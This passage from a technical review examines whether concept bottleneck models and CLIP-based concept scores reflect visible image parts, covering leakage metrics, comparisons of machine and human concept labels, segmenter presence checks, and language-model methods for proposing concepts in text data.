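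$$w_{l,h} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,1 - e^{-\alpha\,\text{IoU}(\text{marked patches},\,G)}\,\big],$$

where IoU is intersection over union, $\alpha$ is a constant, and the average runs over training images with one random visible concept each. A head whose maps usually fall on the concept gets a weight near 1. The new score keeps only the weighted maps:

$$S^{\text{Object}} = \sum_{l,h,i} w_{l,h}\, f_m(A_{l,h})_i .$$

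Suppose one head's maps overlap the outlines with an IoU of 0.5, a second head's maps have an IoU of 0.05, and $\alpha = 4$. Their weights are $1 - e^{-2} = 0.86$ and $1 - e^{-0.2} = 0.18$. If the first head adds 1 to the raw score for "tail" and the second adds 3, the poorly aligned second head supplies 75% of the total. After weighting, they add 0.86 and 0.54, so the second head's share falls to 39%.

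The example also shows a limit of CHILI. It gives each head one fixed weight for all images and concepts, and it still sums over every patch. So if a well-aligned head responds to a cat's face when the phrase is "tail", CHILI keeps almost all of that response.

Kazmierczak and colleagues tested the new score on the two groups of pictures from the first class, those with the part and those without it. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a random picture with the part scores higher than a random picture without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Locate-then-correct is an earlier method that also looks for the attention heads responsible for such errors.

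| Score | MonumAI | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.550 | 0.495 | 0.485 |
| Locate-then-correct | 0.555 | 0.566 | 0.532 |
| CHILI | 0.587 | 0.596 | 0.533 |

CHILI scores highest on each dataset, but its detection is still close to chance and too unreliable to decide whether a part is visible. It would order about 53 of 100 pairs of bird photographs correctly, and 60 of 100 pairs on ImageNet.

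The maps are more useful for showing where a part is, since finding the most tail-like region of a picture is evidently easier than deciding whether that region is a tail. On ImageNet, CHILI's maps had an average IoU of 48% with the true outlines of concepts, compared with 46% for the unweighted maps.

Replacing the raw score with CHILI's in a bottleneck lowered accuracy only slightly, by 0.3 percentage points on MonumAI, 0.75 on ImageNet and 0.15 on the birds. The small drop is convenient for users, but it provides almost no evidence about faithfulness, because Tapli and colleagues got high accuracy from random strings.

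### Close-ups and doubtful labels

The experiment has a confound, which Kazmierczak and colleagues concede. Pictures that lack a part are much more often close-ups, which the researchers think raises the scores. A cat's tail, for example, is usually missing because the photographer moved in on its face, so the comparison both removes the tail and enlarges the cat. If a visible tail and a close-up each added 2 points to the score, pictures with and without tails could have the same average even though CLIP responds to tails.

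So the near-equal averages show that CLIP's score is a poor detector of the part in ordinary photographs, but not that the part has no effect on the score. The score is a poor detector because a bottleneck cannot distinguish which of the two effects raised it.

The bird result has another weakness. CUB has no outlines of the concepts, so the labels come from the object detector Grounding DINO, and "absent" means only that the detector drew no box. One triplet uses the concept "brown or grayish body" for the whip-poor-will, whose body is always that color, so the pictures in its "absent" group are presumably ones where the detector missed the body. The triplet's second class, the rock wren, is also greyish brown.

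Such errors shrink the measured gap. If a share $p$ of the "present" group and a share $q$ of the "absent" group really show the part, a true difference $D$ in average score is measured as $(p-q)D$. For the whip-poor-will, $p$ and $q$ are probably both close to 1, in which case even a perfect scorer would fail half the time. The failure rate of 0.50 on the birds is therefore the least reliable of the three, although it is the most striking. The rate of 0.40 on ImageNet is better evidence because ImageNet's part outlines come from a dataset made for the purpose.

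Removing the part from a picture and leaving the rest alone avoids the close-up problem. In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) blacked out boxes around visible parts and measured how much of each concept score remained. The scores came from trained bottlenecks rather than CLIP itself, but one of these, Label-free CBM, learns its scores by imitating CLIP. Label-free CBM kept 87% of its score on birds and 94% on ImageNet animals, while VLG-CBM kept 90% and 99%. A bottleneck that Jeon and colleagues trained specifically to base its scores on the right part of the image still kept 79% and 88%.

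These percentages make the models look less responsive than they are. Jeon and colleagues passed the scores through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes numbers into the range from 0 to 1 and flattens differences between high scores. For Label-free CBM on birds, the reported ratio of 87% and drop of 0.11 imply squeezed scores of roughly 0.86 before the part was covered and 0.75 after. The raw scores would be about 1.8 and 1.1, a fall of about 40%. Covering the part with a black rectangle therefore does lower the score, but the model still scores the part as present.

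This failure also occurs without CLIP. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained concept models on human labels, using the common version of the CUB dataset in which every bird of a species has the same labels. In one model, each concept score came from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, so they could trace the score to an exact place in the image. Scores for body, wing and tail concepts mostly came from the head. Blurring the head lowered scores for head concepts by 0.755 on a scale from −1 to 1, while blurring other parts lowered scores for concepts about those parts by only 0.135.

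When they trained the same model on separate labels for each photograph, the bias towards the head became much weaker. If the labels never vary within a species, the model can predict them from the head without using the wing, because the head already identifies the species. CLIP's training could have a similar effect, because people who caption a cat photograph rarely mention that the tail is out of frame. This would explain the pattern in the triplets, though neither study tests it.

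### "Spiky" and "spiky durian"

Zang, Yun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Learn Discoverable Visual Concepts* that CLIP does learn concepts such as "spiky" and that badly designed prompts have hidden this. They criticise putting the class name into the concept, as in "spiky durian". CLIP can match that phrase to a picture of a durian by recognising the fruit, whether or not it responds to the spikes.

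The table shows how much the name matters. It gives the percentage of images that CLIP classified correctly with each of four kinds of prompt.

| Prompt | ImageNet | Birds | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name | 71.6 | 63.1 | 91.8 |
| Class name with its own concepts | 75.0 | 63.5 | 92.4 |
| Class name with shuffled concepts | 70.1 | 62.1 | 91.6 |
| Concepts without the class name | 22.1 | 5.3 | 3.6 |

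Replacing the California gull's description with another bird's hardly lowers CLIP's accuracy, as long as the prompt still contains "California gull". Without the name, accuracy collapses. These results undermine earlier claims that CLIP recognises the concepts in such prompts, though it may still recognise some of them. Some of the concepts, such as "a nocturnal bird of prey", are not visible.

Zang and colleagues therefore searched for better concepts. They took objects from the three million captions of a public image collection, asked GPT-3 for visual features of each object, and ranked each concept $c$ by the mutual information

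$$I(c) = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\,\log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)} .$$

Here $x$ is CLIP's score for the concept on an image, and $y$ is 1 if the language model labels the concept as a feature of the object in the caption and 0 otherwise. The measure is high when either value is a good predictor of the other. For penguins, "white belly" ranks well, unlike "popular among kids".

For pictures of birds, human annotators judged that 67% of the most heavily weighted concepts described the picture, compared with 24% when the language model alone supplied the concepts. The full method also retrains CLIP's last projection layer. Training it on ImageNet categories raised the share of correct concepts on birds by a further ten percentage points, which suggests that what the layer learned was not tied to particular species.

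This is a good case against putting class names in prompts, but it does not rebut Kazmierczak and colleagues. Their phrases were already generic ("tail", "wheel", "long pointed beak"), so a class name in the prompt cannot explain their result. Zang and colleagues also did not compare pictures of the same class with and without the part. They had annotators judge the concepts only on correctly classified pictures, where a typical feature of the class is usually in view, so a score that simply followed the class would do well.

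The ranking even favours high scores for hidden parts, because $y$ depends on the object in the caption, not on which parts are visible. If CLIP's score for "orange ear patches" were high for every king penguin, including those seen from behind, the mutual information would be higher than if the score dropped for birds whose ears are hidden. Both sets of findings fit a model that has learned which kinds of things are spiky or white-bellied, and whose scores depend only weakly on whether the spikes or belly can be seen.

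### Newer encoders and chat models

Replacing CLIP with a newer encoder helped only slightly in one test. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) used synthetic pictures of single objects, such as a red striped square, for which the correct concepts are known. They trained Label-free CBM's concept layer on labels from different sources. The layer got 56% of the concepts right with CLIP's labels and 58% with labels from the newer DINOv3. When they instead took the correct labels and flipped a random quarter of them, it got 98%.

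Random errors do little harm because they cancel out in training. Let $\tilde c(x)$ be the machine's label for image $x$, $c^*(x)$ the true one and $f(x)$ the activations of the network. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that the trained layer misses the correct solution by an amount that depends on

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c(x) - c^*(x)) \otimes f(x)\big],$$

which records how the label errors vary together with the activations. Coin-flip errors are unrelated to the activations, so the average is near zero. But if a model labels every cat as having a visible tail, the errors occur exactly where the "cat" activations are high, and the layer learns to treat "cat" as "tail". More training images would not correct this.

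*CI-CBM* (2026) reports that replacing CLIP with SigLIP, another vision-language model, improved the match between bottleneck units and their concepts in most settings. But the test did not use pictures with parts removed, so it doesn't show whether SigLIP would do better on the cats.

Chat models that accept images make a similar mistake in their written answers. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) used objects that lack an essential part, such as an aeroplane without engines, and found that leading models often report the part as visible. According to *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), wrong answers about altered images often match what is normal for the object. Showing the original picture next to the altered one usually helped, but it could worsen answers to questions about whether something was there.

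It is less clear where in these models the error arises. *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) reconstructed pictures from the final image tokens of three such models and found that the altered attribute was still there, so the information had reached the end of the network without determining the answer. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) asked yes-or-no questions about attributes such as colour and material. It found that the image's effect on the answer explained false reports better than the model's leaning without a real image. Language habits are therefore unlikely to be the whole cause, and the image signal itself can suggest an absent attribute.

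### Segmenters that can answer "none"

Promptable segmenters take a phrase and outline what it refers to in an image. *SAM 3* (2025), from Meta, introduced one that separately checks whether the concept is in the image. The model computes a presence score for the whole image and multiplies each candidate region's score by it. If no region's product reaches 0.5, the model returns nothing. CLIP has no such check. It gives every phrase a score and leaves the user to choose a threshold.

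Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Concepts*, tested the check on 2,146 edited pictures with misleading prompts. Some edits gave an object another's pattern, such as a suitcase with giraffe markings for the prompt "giraffe". Others changed the background, such as a teddy bear in snow for "polar bear", or the material, such as an aeroplane made of cloud for "real airplane". The table gives the share of misleading prompts that each system accepted.

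| System | Pattern | Background | Material | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded SAM 2 | 90.5% | 98.1% | 99.3% | 94.5% |
| SAM 3 | 10.3% | 7.9% | 66.3% | 21.2% |
| SAM 3 with GPT-5.5 checking | 8.1% | 12.0% | 29.2% | 13.5% |

The background edits most resemble CLIP's error, because only the surroundings suggest the wrong concept. SAM 3 usually rejects the wrong concept in these images, while Grounded SAM 2 accepts it in nearly all of them. This matters here because Grounded SAM 2 gets its boxes from Grounding DINO, the detector that supplied the bird labels for the CLIP experiment. But the prompts name whole objects, and a model that rejects "polar bear" for a teddy bear might still report a tail on a cat whose tail is hidden.

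The presence check can also reject objects that are in the picture. In *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*, Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026) ran SAM 3 on a test set in which every picture contains something transparent. The model accepted "glass" in 93% of the pictures and "see-through object" in 1%. Before applying the presence score, SAM 3 computes an internal map, which located the right region almost equally well for both phrases (IoU of 0.88 and 0.84). The model had therefore located the glass, but the presence check rejected it because of the wording. In all 18 pairs that Wu and colleagues compared, the plain noun passed more often than the descriptive phrase.

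Language models write descriptive phrases when asked for concepts, so a bottleneck built on SAM 3 could record many visible properties as absent. Fixing the presence score at 1 recovers much of what SAM 3 had discarded, but it also prevents SAM 3 from reporting that nothing in the image matches.

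## Checking machine-labelled concepts against expert labels

Blacking out a wing or a tail tests one concept at a time, whereas Debole and colleagues compared machine-labelled concepts with human labels across whole datasets. They tested Label-free CBM, LaBo and VLG-CBM, but replaced the concept lists written by a language model with attributes that people had already labelled in the pictures.

Giving every model the same list of concepts separates detection errors from proposal errors. When a bottleneck model with a generated list makes a mistake, the cause may be a poor concept or a failure to detect it, and often there is no true label to check against. The original bird lists include "a Mohs hardness of 10" and "a trackpad or mouse", for which the bird dataset has no labels. A shared list also prevents a model from gaining accuracy just by using more concepts. LaBo's original bird list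 had at least 2,000 concepts, while the shared one has 112.

### Three datasets and five models

Shapes3d consists of computer-generated pictures of a single object in a coloured room. Its 42 concepts are ten colours each for the floor, the wall and the object, plus eight sizes and four shapes. The task is to say whether the object is a red pill. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the models predict each person's recorded gender from 39 other attributes, such as "goatee", "wearing lipstick" and "attractive". The third dataset, CUB, covers 200 bird species.

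Debole and colleagues added two models for comparison. One is an ordinary concept bottleneck trained on the human labels. For the other, they asked LLaVA-Phi3, a small chat model that accepts images, a yes-or-no question about every concept in every training picture, and trained the model on the answers. The prompt, which they printed in a 2025 preprint, first gives the picture's class.

### How well the labels match

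The table gives the precision and recall of each model's labels, averaged over concepts, with the human labels taken as correct.

| Labels from | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

CLIP's scores need a cut-off before they become labels. The researchers fitted one for each concept using human labels, which gave CLIP some advantage here.

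Every Shapes3d picture has exactly five true concepts out of 42. At a recall of 0.64 and a precision of 0.18, Grounding DINO would mark about 18 concepts as present, about three of them correctly. Debole and colleagues suspect that the synthetic pictures are too unlike the models' training data, since that data surely included colours and shapes. The wording of the concepts probably also contributes to the errors. The list distinguishes "slightly big", "big", "very big" and "enormous" objects, and nobody could place those boundaries without seeing the rest of the dataset.

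The precision of 0.97 on birds is surprisingly high, because Srivastava and colleagues found that only 72% of the same detector's positive labels on bird photographs were correct. CUB's species-wide labels may partly explain the difference, since a labeller can match them from the species alone, without using the belly or the tail. LLaVA-Phi3 was given the species. VLG-CBM normally runs the detector only on concepts listed for the picture's class, and if Debole and colleagues kept that step, the detector had few chances to detect a concept that wasn't there.

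### Four measures of concept quality

A bottleneck trained on good labels can still learn poor concepts, so Debole and colleagues also evaluated the bottleneck's own scores. Their measure, concept AUC, is the AUC for separating pictures with a concept from pictures without it, averaged over all concepts.

The leakage measure compares two linear classifiers. One predicts the class from the true concept labels, and the other predicts it from the bottleneck's scores. Both begin with only the concept that correlates least with the class, then receive the others one by one in order of relevance. With the first $\ell$ concepts, the gap between them is

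$$\text{gap}_\ell = F_1^{\text{CBM}}(Y;\ell) - F_1^{\text{GT}}(Y;\ell),$$

where $F_1$ is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for the class $Y$, and GT stands for the true labels. For $k$ concepts, the leakage is

$$\text{LEAK} = \frac{1}{kZ}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max(\text{gap}_\ell, 0), \qquad Z = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}F_1^{\text{GT}}(Y;\ell).$$

The order matters because a nearly irrelevant concept should carry little information about the class. If its score predicts the class well, the score must contain information about something other than the concept.

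Suppose two bottlenecks, A and B, tell ducks from geese with three concepts.

| Concepts used so far | $F_1$, true labels | $F_1$, model A | Gap, A | $F_1$, model B | Gap, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cloudy sky" | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| + "brown wings" | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| + "long neck" | 0.90 | 0.88 | −0.02 | 0.55 | −0.35 |

Model A's positive gaps add up to 0.55. The largest total they could have reached is the divisor, $kZ$ = 3 − (0.50 + 0.60 + 0.90) = 1, so the leakage is 0.55. Model A's "cloudy sky" score evidently helps to tell ducks from geese. Model B has a leakage of zero, but only because it is bad at the task. Its scores may be just as contaminated but too noisy to outperform the true labels.

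Debole and colleagues tested the leakage measure on simulated data with 16 concepts, four of which determined the class. Leakage was 0.02 for random scores and 0.001 for true concepts with added noise. It was between 0.58 and 0.96 for scores made from the class itself plus noise. It was also nearly 0.6 for scores that mixed the 16 true concepts with random weights, although these contained nothing from outside the list. High leakage can therefore occur because one concept's score contains information about other concepts, without any hidden clue in the picture.

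Disentanglement measures this mixing directly. A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, predicts each true concept from all the scores. Let $R_{ij}$ be the importance of score $i$ for predicting true concept $j$, and let $P_{ij} = R_{ij}/\sum_\ell R_{i\ell}$ be the same importance as a share of the score's total. Then

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} P_{ij}\log_k P_{ij}$$

is 1 if the score is informative about a single concept and 0 if it is equally informative about all of them. With four concepts, a "bangs" score that says as much about hair colour as about bangs gets $1 - \log_4 2 = 0.5$. The model's disentanglement is the average of the $D_i$, weighted by importance. The formula ignores names, however, so a "bald" score that tracked only hats would get a perfect 1.

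Some concepts really do occur together, such as makeup and lipstick, and a good bottleneck should reproduce that. The fourth measure, the oracle impurity score, therefore trains a second forest to predict the true concepts from the true concepts. It compares the resulting importances $R^{\text{gt}}_{ij}$ with those of the model:

$$\text{OIS} = \frac{2}{k}\sum_{i,j}\big(R_{ij} - R^{\text{gt}}_{ij}\big)^2 .$$

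The ideal impurity score is zero. Across 75 trained models, those with higher concept AUC tended to have higher disentanglement (rank correlation 0.86) and lower impurity (−0.76), so the three measures provide less independent evidence than their number might suggest.

### Right classes from wrong concepts

| Dataset | Model | Class $F_1$ | Concept AUC | Leakage | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
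| Shapes3d | Trained on human labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| | Trained on LLaVA-Phi3 labels | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| | LaBo | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| CelebA | Trained on human labels | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| | Trained on LLaVA-Phi3 labels | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| | LaBo | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
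| | Label-free CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| CUB | Trained on human labels | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| | Trained on LLaVA-Phi3 labels | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| | LaBo | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

On CelebA, Label-free CBM predicts gender almost perfectly, with an $F_1$ of 0.99, but its concept AUC is only 0.41. The bottleneck trained on human labels has a much higher concept AUC, 0.75, and a slightly lower $F_1$, 0.95. Choosing between the two by prediction score would therefore favour the model with less reliable explanations.

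The problem is easier to see on Shapes3d, where a red pill is by definition a red object with a pill shape. Label-free CBM recognises red pills with an $F_1$ of 0.96, yet its "green object" score also responds to green and lime floors and walls, and to lime objects. The final layer can still predict the class by combining such scores, much as it could with scores for random phrases. A "green object" score in an explanation could therefore reflect the colour of a wall.

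On CelebA, the gaps stay positive even when the classifiers use all 39 concepts, so every model, including the one trained on human labels, predicts gender better from its own scores than the linear classifier does from the true labels. Some of this surplus may be harmless, since a score can express how heavy the makeup is while the label says only yes or no. The leakage of 0.99 for the model trained on LLaVA-Phi3's answers is harder to explain this way. A likely cause is the prompt, because telling a chat model that a picture shows a man may influence its answer about a moustache. Consistent with this, two of the most entangled concepts in that model were "goatee" and "wearing lipstick".

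### An AUC below one half

Many of the concept AUCs in the table are well below 0.5, the value expected from random guessing, which makes no sense at face value. If the model trained on LLaVA-Phi3's answers really had an AUC of 0.17 on Shapes3d, reversing its scores would give a good detector with an AUC of 0.83. Debole and colleagues call the measure the area under the ROC curve, which is the ordinary AUC, and their appendix mentions no rescaling.

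In a later paper, *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole and colleagues evaluated four of the same model types on the same datasets. The class $F_1$ and disentanglement scores are almost identical to the earlier ones, but the concept AUCs are not. Each cell below gives the earlier value and then the later one.

| Model | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on human labels | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.75 / 0.93 | 0.91 / 0.97 |
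| LaBo | 0.31 / 0.72 | 0.38 / 0.66 | 0.25 / 0.66 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.31 / 0.72 | 0.41 / 0.68 | 0.25 / 0.45 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.24 / 0.68 | 0.32 / 0.62 | 0.79 / 0.91 |

No fixed formula converts the earlier values into the later ones, because an earlier value of 0.25 on CUB corresponds to both 0.66 and 0.45. The earlier values could be areas under a precision–recall curve, where random guessing scores roughly the share of pictures that show the concept. That share averages 12% on Shapes3d and about 20% on the other two datasets. This explanation is only a guess, and the later values are safer to interpret.

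The main finding still holds after the change of scale. On CelebA, Label-free CBM scores 0.68 and the model trained on human labels scores 0.93, so Label-free CBM's concepts are weak detectors on this scale, though still better than guessing. On the birds, it scores 0.45, which is no better than guessing under either interpretation of the score.

### Limits of the comparison

The models used as annotators were old or small even when the study appeared. Debole and colleagues chose models that concept bottlenecks commonly use, and they expected larger ones to label better but need more computing power. A current multimodal model would presumably do much better at naming the colour of a wall, so the Shapes3d figures are weak evidence of how well machines label today. The gap between class accuracy and concept quality, however, does not depend on any particular annotator.

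Training on human labels does not remove leakage either. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes leakage as the first major problem that researchers identified in concept bottlenecks, and the early bottlenecks all learned from human labels. In the CelebA comparison, the model trained on human labels leaks about as much as LaBo, mainly through "big lips" and "bald".

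Low leakage often reflects poor predictions, as with model B in the duck example. VLG-CBM's leakage on Shapes3d is only 0.06, but its class $F_1$ is also low, at 0.52. If colours and shapes are equally common, only one picture in 40 shows a red pill, and a classifier that always answered "no" would have an $F_1$ of about 0.49 when averaged over the two answers. VLG-CBM does only slightly better, so it has almost no information about the class to leak.

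Another reason leakage on CUB is near zero is that a full set of the species-wide labels already identifies the species, so a bottleneck's scores can hardly do better. The ordering of the concepts on CUB is also doubtful, because it depends on their correlation with the species number, and the 200 species are numbered arbitrarily.

Saralajew and colleagues examined how reliable these bird labels are. A single crowd worker marked the attributes for each photograph, so these are not really expert labels. The species-wide labels agree with the labels for individual photographs on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Counting only labels the worker was sure of raises agreement to just 84%. Some of the disagreement comes from mistakes, such as a worker describing a bird's body and tail when only its head was visible. Much of it comes from parts that are out of view and from differences between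 males and females.

A bottleneck that reported exactly what each worker saw would therefore score about 82% on the usual concept test, while a model that recognised the species and looked up its attributes would score 100%. Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers on the true labels for individual photographs, and the best one identified the species in 37.5% of cases. This is not a strict upper limit, because the labels are noisy and an image can show finer gradations than yes or no. But most bird bottlenecks are much more accurate, which makes it seem less likely that they reason from the listed attributes.

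### Asking people which explanation they prefer

For most tasks, nobody has labelled the concepts. In *CBX-Bench*, Karadag, Oklan and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for labels by having people compare explanations from two bottlenecks. They showed people a picture, its true class, and each bottleneck's prediction and five main concepts, then asked which explanation was more useful. Three people judged each of 900 comparisons, and all three agreed on 31% of them.

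To make this cheaper, five small multimodal models scored the explanations from 1 to 9. Their summed scores matched 71% of the clear human preferences and 83% of the unanimous ones, while random rankings would match 50%. The scores could help filter out obviously silly explanations, but they are a poor substitute for labels, because a typical concept such as "long tail" may seem convincing whether or not the bottleneck detected a tail. The display also rescales the five contributions to add up to 1, which hides how much the decision depends on other concepts. Srivastava and colleagues showed that it can depend on them a great deal for Label-free CBM on birds.

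### Repairing the labels with a few hundred pictures

*Concepts Worth Having*, from May 2026, instead has people label a small part of the data. Its model, VH-CBM, starts with 40 fully labelled pictures and adds the equivalent of 60 more in each of five rounds, for a total equivalent to 340. That is 0.7% of the training pictures in Shapes3d and 7% in CUB. In CUB, where each bird picture has 112 concepts to label, this still requires about 38,000 yes-or-no answers.

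VH-CBM spreads these labels to other pictures through a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts an unknown value from known values nearby. An image encoder, either CLIP or DINOv3, turns each picture into a vector $\mathbf{z}$. The influence of picture $a$ on picture $b$ depends on the distance between their vectors,

$$K(\mathbf{z}^{(a)}, \mathbf{z}^{(b)}) = \alpha^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\mathbf{z}^{(a)} - \mathbf{z}^{(b)}\|^2}{2\rho^2}\right),$$

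where training sets the scale $\alpha$ and the reach $\rho$. At a distance of $\rho$, the influence is 61% of its maximum, and at $3\rho$ it is about 1%. A picture far from all labelled ones gets an uncertain prediction, and each new round of labelling concentrates on the most uncertain concepts. A linear layer then learns the classes from the predicted concepts, using the whole training set.

People decide what "striped wing" means, and the method uses the encoder only to measure how similar pictures are, never to compare a picture with a phrase. Debole and colleagues argue that CLIP is more reliable at judging similarity than at labelling single concepts, and the results support them. The table gives the $F_1$ score for concepts, including those in Derma, a set of skin photographs in which the concepts are seven types of lesion.

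| Model | Shapes3d | CelebA | Derma | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBo | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary bottleneck, 340 labelled pictures | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| VH-CBM with CLIP | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| VH-CBM with DINOv3 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Ordinary bottleneck, all labels | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.86 |

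The strongest evidence for human labels comes from the skin photographs. The three machine-labelled models had concept AUCs between 0.50 and 0.57, close to guessing, while VH-CBM reached 0.88 with CLIP and 0.92 with DINOv3. Its probabilities were also far better calibrated, meaning that when it gave a concept a 70% chance, the concept was present about 70% of the time. Its calibration error was 0.02 to 0.04 on all four datasets, compared with 0.77 to 0.89 for LaBo.

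Much of the gain seems to come from the labels, and less from the Gaussian process. A linear classifier trained on the same vectors and a similar number of labels did about as well or better in two of eight comparisons (CelebA and Derma with DINOv3). Choosing the most uncertain concepts helped little, and on Derma with DINOv3, random choice gave a higher concept $F_1$ (0.70 against 0.66).

With DINOv3, VH-CBM's class $F_1$ on the birds rose to 0.88, well above the 0.69 of the fully labelled bottleneck. A stronger image encoder may explain the difference, but leakage could also contribute, and Debole and colleagues did not report it for VH-CBM. Pictures of the same species probably lie close together in the encoder's space, so the Gaussian process could transfer the label "striped tail" from one bird to another whose tail is hidden. That would count as correct under CUB's species-wide labels.

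## Concepts proposed for text data and for text classifiers

Collections of text rarely come with labelled attributes, so researchers usually have a language model propose the concepts. A political scientist may want to know which topics distinguish Republican from Democratic speeches, which is a question about the data. Someone who uses a classifier may want to know which properties of a speech lead the classifier to label it Republican, and that can't be determined from a list of real differences between the parties.

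### Asking what separates two groups of texts

The most direct method is to show a language model texts from two groups and ask how they differ. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) did this with GPT-3 in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*. On 54 tasks, a small version of GPT-3 gave a description similar to the human one 7% of the time. Training it to describe such differences and checking its proposals against more texts raised this to 61%.

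Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, developed this into D5, which also tells the model what the user wants to learn, such as how the side effects of two drugs differ. D5 sets aside half of each collection for later tests. From the other half, it shows GPT-3 small samples of texts until it has 60 hypotheses, each of which is true or false of a single text, such as "mentions lack of legroom". A second language model, the validator, estimates how far hypothesis $h$ holds for text $x$, as a number $T'(h,x)$ between 0 and 1. The score of a hypothesis is the difference between its averages in groups A and B:

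$$V'(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim A}[T'(h,x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim B}[T'(h,x)].$$

If complaints about legroom average 0.4 in one airline's reviews and 0.1 in another's, the score is the difference, 0.3. D5 reports the hypotheses whose difference has a p-value below 0.001, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large.

On 300 synthetic problems with a known answer, D5 with GPT-4 as the proposer found the answer 27% of the time with the validator and 8% without it. Current models would presumably do better, but the gap suggests that many fluent proposals fail a simple check against the texts.

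On 675 real problems, D5 produced 3,296 discoveries. Crowdworkers checked 21 of them on texts that D5 had set aside, and Zhong and colleagues kept 13. The researchers had picked the 21 partly because they seemed likely to pass, so 13 out of 21 is not a success rate. The validator scored each of the 13 higher than the crowdworkers did, with an average of 0.29 compared with 0.12. Some of this gap is expected, because D5 reports hypotheses that score high, and it computes the scores on the same half of the data that it used to generate the hypotheses.

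Language models and people can also make detection errors similar to CLIP's. Crowdworkers were warned that "Really love the flight!!" does not mention a good breakfast, even though happy passengers often praise the food. Other errors come from the wording of the hypothesis. When D5 compared reviews of two airlines, it proposed "mentions American Airlines' staff being unfriendly and unhelpful". Only reviews of American Airlines can satisfy this hypothesis, so it would separate the two groups of reviews even if both airlines had equally unfriendly staff.

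### Choosing the features before naming them

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents HypotheSAEs, a method that uses the language model only at the end. An embedding model first turns each text into a list of 1,536 numbers, which a sparse autoencoder breaks down into features. For speeches in the US Congress, the autoencoder has 4,096 features, of which at most 32 can be active in one text.

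A regression then predicts the outcome $y$, such as the speaker's party, from the matrix $Z$ of feature activations. For a numerical outcome, it chooses the weights $\beta$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\|y - Z\beta\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\beta\|_1 .$$

HypotheSAEs adjusts $\lambda$ until exactly 20 features have a nonzero weight. For each of these, GPT-4o receives ten texts that activate the feature strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and writes three candidate labels. A smaller model then applies each label to 200 texts, and HypotheSAEs keeps the label that best separates strong from weak activations. One label for a feature that predicts clicks on headlines was "mentions being surprised or shocked".

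This order allows the selection to use all 114,000 training excerpts from Congress, far more than fit in a prompt. The risk is a naming error at the end, because the regression selected the feature and not the words. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. Let $S$ be the separation, the difference in average outcome between texts with and without some property, for outcomes between 0 and 1. If $Z$ now stands for "the feature fires" and $\hat Z$ for "the label applies", then

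$$|S(\hat Z) - S(Z)| \leq \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision},\,\text{recall})}{\min(P(\hat Z = 0),\,P(Z = 0))} .$$

Suppose a feature has a separation of 0.30, and the feature and its label are each absent from 95% of texts. With a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.85, the bound is 0.15/0.95, or about 0.16, so the label must have a separation of at least 0.14. If recall drops to 0.65, the bound rises to 0.37, which is larger than the feature's separation, so it no longer guarantees that the label has any separation.

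To test the 20 labels, GPT-4o-mini marks which ones apply to each text in a held-out set, and a joint regression measures what each label adds beyond the others. Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and names its neurons, BERTopic names clusters of similar texts, and HypoGeniC prompts a language model for hypotheses directly. The table shows how many of 20 hypotheses were significant on each dataset.

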